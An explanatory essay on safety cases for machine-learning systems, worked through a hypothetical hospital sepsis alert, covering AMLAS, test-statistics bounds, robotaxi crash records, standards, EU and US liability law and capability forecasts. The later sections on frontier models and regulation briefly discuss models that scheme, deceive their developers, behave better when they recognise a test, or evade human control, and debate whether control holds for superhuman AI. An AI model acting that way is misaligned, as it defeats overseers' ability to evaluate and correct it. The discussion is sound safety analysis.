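A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A hospital might claim that its sepsis alert is safe enough for adults in the emergency department. Its evidence might be a test in which the model caught 90 per cent of septic patients. To connect this evidence to the claim, the hospital also has to argue that the test patients resemble its own, that staff will notice enough of the patients the model misses, and that nurses will have time to answer the alerts. Each of these is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, so that readers can spot any claim that lacks evidence.

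Somebody must also define "safe enough". British regulators want risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that whoever is responsible for a risk keeps reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule provides a stopping point, which Möller and Hansson's definition of safety lacks, but it gives less guidance about the worst imaginable outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite. Under the rule, hardly any precaution would then cost too much.

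### From the hospital's requirement to the model's

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), explains how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a machine learning component. The process, developed at the University of York, has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It yields 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a component that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brakes.

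In the first stage, engineers take a requirement on the whole system and work out the component's share of it. The system requirement comes from a hazard analysis, such as the STPA in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) of an algorithm that predicts sepsis in premature babies. Suppose the hospital's analysis leads to the requirement that at least 90 per cent of septic patients start treatment within three hours of the first signs. Staff act in time on 95 per cent of correct alerts, and without any alert they notice 60 per cent of the patients the model misses. These figures are invented. If the model flags a share s of septic patients, then:

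Share treated in time = 0.95 × s + 0.60 × (1 − s)

For this to reach 90 per cent, s must be at least 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86 per cent. A model set to catch 80 per cent of cases, as COMPOSER was, would fall just short, with 88 per cent of patients treated in time. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals installed. The model caught 33 per cent of cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. If it caught the same share in this hospital, about 72 per cent of septic patients would be treated in time.

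Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to allow for human factors such as automation bias at this stage. If the nurses start to wait for the alert and notice only 40 per cent of the patients it misses, the model has to catch 91 per cent instead of 86. The vendor therefore needs to know how the nurses work before setting the model's target.

The second stage turns the component's share into measurable requirements. AMLAS always calls for two kinds, performance and robustness. The performance requirements might be to flag at least 86 per cent of septic patients and to raise no more than four alerts an hour, which is all that one nurse can check. Engineers need the limit on alerts because a model that flagged every patient would meet the first requirement. The robustness requirements might be that the model still flags 86 per cent of septic patients in every age group, and when a blood result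 is late.

In the third stage, engineers specify the data under four headings:

- **Relevance.** The records should come from hospitals that take the same measurements about as often.
- **Completeness.** They should cover the full range of patients, including those with rare immune disorders.
- **Accuracy.** Doctors should agree on which past patients had sepsis. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists settled each label together instead of by majority vote.
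- **Balance.** No important group should be scarce. DeepMind trained a model to predict acute kidney failure on data in which 93.6 per cent of patients were male.

Developers then train several candidate models, choose one and record their reasons. In the fifth stage, other people test it on data the developers have never seen, perhaps from a different hospital. If the model catches 90 per cent of the septic patients in this test, the testers need roughly 200 septic patients to be 95 per cent confident that the true figure is at least 86 per cent. They need about 200 more for each age group they want to check separately.

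The last stage covers installation and use. The hospital can first run the model on current patients without showing anyone its alerts, and compare those alerts with what staff noticed unaided. The hospital must also keep checking the assumptions behind the earlier stages, such as how quickly blood results arrive, and repeat this stage whenever the vendor updates the model.

AMLAS covers only the component. It assumes that the system requirement is correct, which the hospital has to justify elsewhere in the safety case. If some patients need treatment within one hour but the requirement allows longer, those patients could die even if all six stages succeed. The method is meant mainly for models trained in advance on labelled examples, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to programs that learn by trial and error.

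In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure no drug to raise it and little or no fluid. In 984,269 recorded situations, doctors had made one of these decisions 21,489 times, and the program would have made one 20,079 times. After they retrained the program with a penalty for such decisions, its number fell to 18,929, 12 per cent below the doctors' figure.

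The study shows that engineers can define a clinical hazard in a way that lets them count it and train a program to avoid it. It is weaker evidence that the program is safe, because the counts come from the training data, whereas AMLAS calls for a test on separate data. Doctors may also have had good reasons for their decisions that the records do not show, and experts disagree on where low blood pressure begins.

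### What a clean test record can show

Two hundred patients are enough to check a requirement of 86 per cent. Much rarer failures take far more testing. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see none can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

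(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Three hundred trials without a failure show a failure rate below 1 per cent, and about three million show a rate below one in a million. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so testers would then need 4.7 million trials to show the same one-in-a-million rate. A hospital that admitted 100 new patients a day would take 82 years to reach three million. Counting every hourly score as a trial would not speed this up, because a model that misses a patient at noon will probably miss the same patient at one o'clock.

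Testing a component and its guard separately can reduce the number of trials needed, but the guard has to be tested on failures that rarely occur. If the component fails once in 10,000 uses and the guard misses one failure in 100, harm follows once in a million uses. To show this, testers need 30,000 trials of the component without a failure, plus 300 component failures that the guard catches every time. Waiting for 300 failures to occur naturally would take three million uses. Engineers have to provoke failures instead, for example by feeding in corrupted measurements, and these may be easier to catch than natural ones.

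### When test evidence stops applying

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, account for this by measuring reliability as the probability that a model misclassifies an input drawn at random from its operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The same model can therefore be reliable in one hospital but not in another. For example, the average error of Model A, which was wrong about most rare patients, rises from 1.59 to 3.95 per cent if such patients make up 5 per cent of the total instead of 1 per cent.

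The National Academies committee describes this happening when developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and then install it at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. Detectors meant to flag unfamiliar cases have a similar weakness. Engineers test them on unusual cases they already know about, and the committee points out that nobody can check before deployment whether future surprises will resemble those.

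An update creates a different problem, because three million clean trials of the old model did not test the new one. Rerunning the old test cases on the new version will reveal many new faults, but each time developers adjust the model in response to the results, they fit it more closely to those cases. The hospital therefore needs some fresh cases for every update, and it has to collect them faster than the vendor releases new versions.

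### The robotaxi record

Driverless taxis now have one of the largest public safety records of any system that relies on machine learning. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reports about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts in this table are calculated from the reductions that Waymo reports.

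| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are enough to support a strong conclusion, even though the number is small. By the same reasoning as before, three crashes are compatible with an underlying average of up to about 7.8. Even at that rate, Waymo's cars would have 87 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, provided the human benchmark is right. Showing that a system beats a fairly high human rate takes much less driving than showing that a failure almost never happens. To show a death rate below one per 100 million miles, for instance, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death, which is more than Waymo has driven in these cities.

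An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion from older data, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

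The exception shows why an overall total can mislead. Atlanta accounts for only 8.6 million of Waymo's miles. At the average rate for the five areas, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record in Atlanta could not show that the cars are safer there. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The record is therefore good evidence about those roads but weak evidence about others, such as an unmapped mountain pass. Miles driven before a software change are also weaker evidence about the version now in use.

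### What technical standards require

Few developers can collect 271 million miles of evidence before they sell anything, so safety standards also regulate how engineers work. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and several industries have their own versions. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level, which limits how often the function may fail when needed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that software developers meet higher levels by using more rigorous methods, because software faults come from design and have no natural failure rate to measure.

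Many of those methods do not carry over to machine learning. Developers of ordinary software can analyse the code line by line or prove that it has certain properties. Khlaaf points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so a developer could follow every recommended step and still not know how the model will behave.

Standards bodies have begun to fill this gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers functional safety and AI, but as a technical report it contains no binding requirements. For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, developers write a safety case that covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and precautions, with evidence and reasoning for each claim.

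Aviation authorities started with the least autonomous systems. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's first usable guidance covered only machine learning that assists a person. The agency extended it in March 2024 to systems that work as a team with people. That July, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety, which is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a set of certification rules. These documents describe how to justify a number, but a hospital would still have to choose how many septic patients its model may miss.

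### Two engineering cultures

Machine learning researchers usually start with existing data and compare learning methods by the accuracy of the resulting models. The National Academies committee calls this learner-centric evaluation. Safety engineers start with how people will use the system, then specify what evidence to collect. The committee calls tests of the complete system in its real setting application-centric. It found little research, few standards and little established practice for such tests once a model is installed.

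The difference affects which failures get attention. Machine learning researchers have concentrated on performance under expected conditions and, more recently, under conditions slightly different from those in training. They have largely neglected how a system recovers from something nobody predicted. The committee concluded that safely putting learned components into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline, in which each group adopts some of the other's methods.

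The committee suggests starting with a catalogue of scenarios and setting a separate accuracy target for each, so that training cannot sacrifice accuracy in rare scenarios to improve the average. For the hospital, one scenario might be a chemotherapy patient who arrives at night, when the laboratory is slow. The committee also wants a separate verification team to decide what test data it needs. It would have several teams write the requirements independently and treat agreement among them as a good sign, though agreement means less if the teams have the same background.

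### Defining where a system may operate

A scenario catalogue must be finite, so developers of self-driving cars limit it with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf argues that developers of every AI system should define one before they assess its risks. Without one, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its risks to be evaluated. Aviation regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than a "generic" vehicle.

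Khlaaf's version goes beyond roads and weather to include the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise, the groups that discrimination law protects, and the assets at stake. The hospital could define its domain as adult emergency patients with recent blood results, at times when a nurse is free to answer alerts. When no nurse is free, the alert is outside its domain, even if the model is working perfectly.

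The proposal depends on distinguishing safety from alignment. Khlaaf treats acting according to human values as a requirement on what a model should do, like the requirement that a self-driving car move into the correct lane before a turn. Safety concerns the harm the car could do while meeting that requirement, for instance by forcing another driver to brake hard. Showing that a model does what people intended is therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

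Like STPA, this approach suits a hospital with one use in mind better than the developer of a general-purpose model, who would need a separate assessment for each intended use. It also does little about misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will ignore the developer's list of approved uses, so the developer has to find out what the model can do outside that list.

### Safety cases for frontier models

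Companies that build the most capable AI models have borrowed the safety case. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed using safety cases for these models in 2024, as did Marie Buhl and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute has since drawn up templates, including one for arguing that a model can't enable new kinds of cyberattack. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

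Unlike the hospital's safety case, these cases mostly concern a model and the safeguards its developer adds, rather than one product in one setting. They also focus on very large harms. Clymer and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, so a chatbot that gave a few patients fatal advice would fall outside their definition. The main evidence is usually tests showing that the finished model lacks a dangerous ability or does not behave dangerously.

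Feakins and colleagues object most strongly to the timing of safety cases for frontier models. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They think proposals for frontier models rely too much on test results. In their view, a developer should also explain how it filtered the training data, why it chose one training method over another, and how it will respond to problems until it withdraws the model. They also criticize the form of some cases, such as the cyberattack template, in which one claim rests directly on evidence with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient.

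They illustrate their alternative with the hazards of a model that pretends to share its developers' goals and a model that can help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards, and they want a named person or organisation to accept any remaining risk. For example, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that used a training method to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, a model would still scheme 10,000 times in a million tasks, so accepting the remaining risk would be a serious decision.

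Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals they criticize already answer part of the criticism. Clymer and colleagues focus on release but say that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps throughout a system's life. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute also cover development and risk assessment, and suggest a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues consider these passages insufficiently detailed, and object that separate cases for separate stages would not account for how the stages affect one another.

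Starting from the model also makes sense because a developer who could show that a model is unable to help build a weapon in any setting would not have to list the settings. This is hard to show, because the prompts, memory and tools around a model can add to its abilities, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case found. But a developer needs this kind of claim before publishing a model's weights.

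A record of careful design decisions is weaker evidence of safety for a machine learning model than for an aircraft. An aerospace engineer can usually explain from physics why a thicker spar makes a wing less likely to break, but a developer who filters the training data can rarely predict what the model will still be able to do without testing it. The safety argument for a model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished product. However, the 3 ÷ n bound holds only if trials resemble real use, and it fails if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it. Developers need both design records and test results because both are weak evidence.

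### Whether safety cases encourage people to fool themselves

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to notice evidence that it is. In 2006, fourteen people died when a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. Feakins and colleagues call this kind of document "paper safety".

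Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases for frontier models make people reason worse, and wants developers to publish risk reports instead. The author of a risk report has to assess how dangerous the model is, and can conclude that it is very dangerous without having failed at the task. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a proper safety case already collect evidence about risk from the beginning of development. Starting early helps because engineers can still change the design when they find a problem, but it does not remove the bias toward concluding that the system is safe, since a team that has worked on a product for two years has a strong motive to believe in it.

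Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read the safety case alongside a risk case, in which a second group argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and were considered and rejected by Britain's Ministry of Defence. That history is not a strong argument against using the two together. A better reason for caution is that the second group would achieve little unless it had access to the model, time to test it and some power to delay its release.

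The evidence for independent testing is clearer. Hospitals across the United States were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. AMLAS requires independent testing before installation, and Hawkins and colleagues advise making the testers more independent as the model becomes more critical. With little effort, a hospital's managers can also write down, before anyone sees the test results, which results would make them refuse the alert and which would later make them switch it off.

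## Who is responsible in law for a component

A hospital's managers can refuse an alert or switch it off, but they depend on the law to make its vendor disclose a fault or compensate an injured patient. Lawmakers first have to choose whether to regulate the model, the product that contains it, or how people use it.

A regulator of models deals with few developers. It can demand tests, security measures and incident reports before any product exists, but it learns little about the nurses or thresholds in a hospital that uses the model. A regulator of products can judge whether a device's error rate is acceptable for its stated purpose and order the manufacturer to fix the device, though it may never see the underlying model's training data. A regulator of uses can ban a practice regardless of the technology involved, but it often learns of violations only from complaints. The European Union's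 AI Act combines all three approaches, while American law mostly keeps them separate.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. An AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model normally becomes part of a system when somebody adds an interface, so the Commission expects most AI agents to count as systems.

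The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority for something other than personal activity. If a vendor builds a sepsis alert on another company's general-purpose model, that company is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the alert, and the hospital that uses the alert is the deployer.

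Model providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, including documenting their models for companies that build on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, report incidents and protect them against cyberattack. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm that the most capable models could spread through many products.

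The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. One group is systems with listed uses, such as biometric identification. The other is systems that are products, or safety components of products, for which existing EU safety law requires an outside assessment. For medical devices, this means roughly Class IIa and above, according to an expert quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A sepsis alert would almost certainly be a medical device in its own right.

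Legal responsibility for AI inside another product depends largely on whether the AI counts as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of that term in July. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency qualifies only if its failure would create such a danger.

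The second test matters because the provider defines the intended purpose. A vendor might sell a program that sorts a ward's patient list and describe it as a convenience. If nurses come to rely on it to decide whom to see first, its failure could endanger patients, however the vendor described it. Neither test clearly covers a convenience feature that causes harm by working as designed, as happens in many of the accidents Leveson studies.

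### Building on another company's model

The vendor of the sepsis alert is its provider from the start. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, other companies can become providers by putting their own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing an existing system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that bought a general chatbot and set it to look for sepsis in patients' notes could become a provider through this change of purpose. It would then have a provider's obligations, which few hospitals have the staff to meet.

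The chatbot's original provider would have to help, and the 2026 amendments specify that this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use, and a hospital that overlooked the sentence might lack the information it needed to meet its own obligations.

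The vendor is better protected because it must have a written agreement with the model's developer that sets out the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this rule, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Since the amendments, a company that breaks either rule can be fined.

A vendor may also retrain the model for medical work. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes Commission guidance under which the vendor becomes the provider of a new model if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Few medical vendors will come close to that threshold. The test is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since a little retraining can undo its refusals.

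### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices. Lawmakers said they did this because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. They also moved machinery largely out of the AI Act and into its own safety law, which must have corresponding requirements by August 2028. Medical devices remain under the AI Act, though the Commission can waive duties that device law already covers. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) expected the coming revision of device law to settle most of the overlap.

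A design already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its provider changes it significantly, and the exemption covers new units of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. The exemption spares providers from reassessing every old product, but it gives them a reason to leave an old design alone when a significant change would make it safer. Device law continues to apply in the meantime.

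### Compensation for defective software

Authorities enforce the AI Act mainly with fines and orders, but an injured patient who wants compensation will usually rely on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, now covers software and AI, and allows claimants to seek compensation for psychological harm.

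The Directive also covers the makers of components, including software. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the patient can recover the full amount from either the component's maker or the product's manufacturer. The component's maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the product was sound when sold if a later update under its control introduced the defect.

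A patient with no access to a model would find it hard to prove that the model was defective. However, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, claimants can obtain evidence, and courts can in some circumstances presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that lawmakers had to correct this date after publication. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of member states had published draft bills. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to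 rely on the older rules for a while.

### American laws on developers and on products

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

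| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, in stages |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes, with anonymous reporting |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference. New York weakened its law before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is small for a company with revenue over $500 million.

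These laws concern only very large harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. A sepsis alert that missed 60 patients would not meet this second condition.

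American sector regulators judge the finished product. The manufacturer of an FDA-cleared medical device needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorised a plan for that kind of change. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve cars before sale, but it can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. After one of its cars collided with a bus in 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles. The recall concerned how the car behaved behind a bus and did not require anyone to decide whether the model was safe in general.

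### An update that misses patients

Suppose that in 2029 a European hospital uses a sepsis alert that has been subject to the new rules since it went on sale. The vendor switches the alert to the developer's newest general-purpose model without rechecking the threshold. The old version flagged 880 out of 1,000 septic patients. The new one flags 780, missing the 120 the old version missed and 100 more.

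Before releasing the update, the vendor had to decide whether it was a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The vendor can find out whether an update affects compliance only by testing it, so in practice it has to test every update.

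The duties of the three parties differ between Europe and the United States:

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model and give the vendor the agreed information | Comply with state frontier laws, which do not cover this harm |
| Vendor | Assess the update, report serious incidents, correct the fault | Seek clearance for a significant change or follow an authorised plan, report deaths and serious injuries |
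| Hospital | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the alert, keep logs, report serious incidents | Report deaths to the FDA and the vendor, and serious injuries to the vendor |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's European duties, which include keeping logs for at least six months. An incident counts as serious if the system leads to a death "directly or indirectly", so the hospital must report such an incident even if a nurse could have noticed the patient without the alert. National authorities supervise the alert, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the model. The amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also made the model, but not for medical devices. One authority therefore has to tell the other that the two cases are connected.

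A patient harmed by late treatment could sue the vendor without proving that it was careless. The nurse's failure to notice the patient would not reduce what the vendor owed. The patient could also sue the developer, which would probably reply that its model worked as documented and that the vendor had chosen the wrong threshold. If that were true, the vendor would pay. If the developer had made the alert defective by changing the model without notice, it might have to pay too. The hospital could be liable for negligence under national law, for example if it ignored instructions to check the threshold after each update.

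The patient's main difficulty is proving causation. Suppose, as in the hospital's earlier calculation, that staff act in time on 95 per cent of correct alerts and notice 60 per cent of the patients the model misses. Of the 220 patients the new version misses, 88 get treatment too late. The old version would have flagged 40 of those 88, and staff would have treated 38 of the 40 in time. A patient who knows only that there was no alert can therefore show a 43 per cent chance (38 of 88) that the update caused the delay, and the claim would fail in a court that required more than 50 per cent.

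If someone reruns the old version on the patient's records and it raises an alert, the chance rises to 95 per cent. The right to obtain evidence may therefore decide the case, but only if the vendor has kept the old version and the hospital has kept the data. Six months of logs may not be enough for a patient who sues two years later. Hospitals should keep the inputs longer and require the vendor by contract to preserve each version.

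In the United States, the patient's compensation would depend mainly on state law about negligence and defective products. The frontier laws would not help the patient, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations.

### Arguments for regulating models and uses

Regulating models gives authorities information that regulators of products such as medical devices or vehicles would not get. Illinois requires large developers to submit regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such risks. Laws on models also apply to the developer, the only company that can correct a flaw at its source when several products share it, or decline to publish the weights.

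The weakness of these laws is that they set their threshold by computing power, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The Illinois General Assembly acknowledged in the findings of a separate bill that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. A regulator of models also cannot sensibly decide how many septic patients a model may miss, because that depends on who is watching the patients.

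Regulating products and uses answers that question and draws on existing expertise in medicine and transport, but it works less well when a system's purpose is unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern, which also makes it hard to know when a modification brings new obligations.

The EU's new ban on sexual images of real people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026, combines the approaches. Deployers break the law only if they use a system to make such images. Providers break it if they design a system to make them, or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards may be inside the model, such as training it to refuse, or outside it, such as filters and tools that detect abusive accounts. Because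 a model has no way to verify consent, lawmakers expect providers that sell systems for making intimate images to build in a way to collect and prove consent.

Responsibility is harder to assign when moderate harms are spread across many products. If a flaw in one general-purpose model caused two deaths through each of 40 medical products, the 80 deaths would not meet Illinois's definition of a catastrophe, and each vendor would report only two. Regulators could detect the pattern if every incident report named the underlying model and its version.

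## What each forecast of capability asks of engineers

Incident reports prevent harm only if engineers and regulators can act on them before newer models replace the ones that failed. How much time they have depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly people adopt it. People still disagree about both, much as they did when Varshney wrote in 2016, and what engineers should work on first depends on which forecast they accept.

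### AI that stays under human direction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that safety is not a model property, compare AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because developers have to turn new methods into products and organisations then have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines.

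Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which did well in its developer's tests and badly in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the tests, the model was therefore partly detecting that a doctor suspected sepsis, although its alerts were supposed to come before that suspicion.

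Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for safety on a separate argument. They think the real danger is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that the word "intelligence" obscures this. Greater capability may give an AI more power, which may lead to a loss of control. They would intervene at the first step by withholding power from capable systems. They also doubt that AI can be much more capable than people who use AI. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they later wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

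"AI as Normal Technology" recommends mostly conventional engineering, including fail-safes, least privilege, monitoring, and actions that people can reverse. It opposes having a person approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without scrutiny or lose out to a less careful competitor. It places defences against misuse mainly downstream of the model, and argues that society as a whole needs resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

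In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their economic forecast but thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous models. They acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who can use a new model without first reorganising a company. But software tools that anyone could download have found security flaws at superhuman scale for years, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. Restricting the best models would help for a few months at most, they argue, before openly published ones caught up.

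They also admit that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended and that governments' work on resilience has been underwhelming. This is the weak point of their programme, because it needs many institutions to act and so far few have. The hospital with the sepsis alert, for example, would have to find and fix the flaws in its record system before an attacker with a new model found them.

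### Superintelligence within a decade

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), that within 2 to 10 years AI will start to improve itself in a loop that ends in superintelligence. The loop would run inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools quickly and face little regulation, so most of the barriers that slow adoption in a hospital would not apply.

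The group sees no reason why progress should stop at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that self-driving cars took two decades to develop because learning on real roads is slow and dangerous. The group replies that some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so the delay reflects how little the software learned from each hour, and that can improve. The group also answers the objection that intelligence is too vague to compare, by parodying it with the argument that no machine can be larger than a person because size has several dimensions, even though a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person.

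It also argues that the boldest users determine the speed of adoption, citing a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. The same passage states that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with COMPOSER's results in San Diego.

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, because it gives people more time, but thinks control fails once AI goes beyond that level. By analogy, ordinary computer security can stop a petty criminal, but a spy agency facing a hostile state must also make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy. Under this forecast, engineers would need to put alignment first and, before anyone deploys the model, have strong evidence that it has worked.

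Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could remove some of them, for instance by persuading officials to drop bureaucratic requirements. The two sides could therefore agree on how fast models will improve and still disagree about whether laws, permissions and institutions would continue to constrain them.

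### General agents that work alongside people

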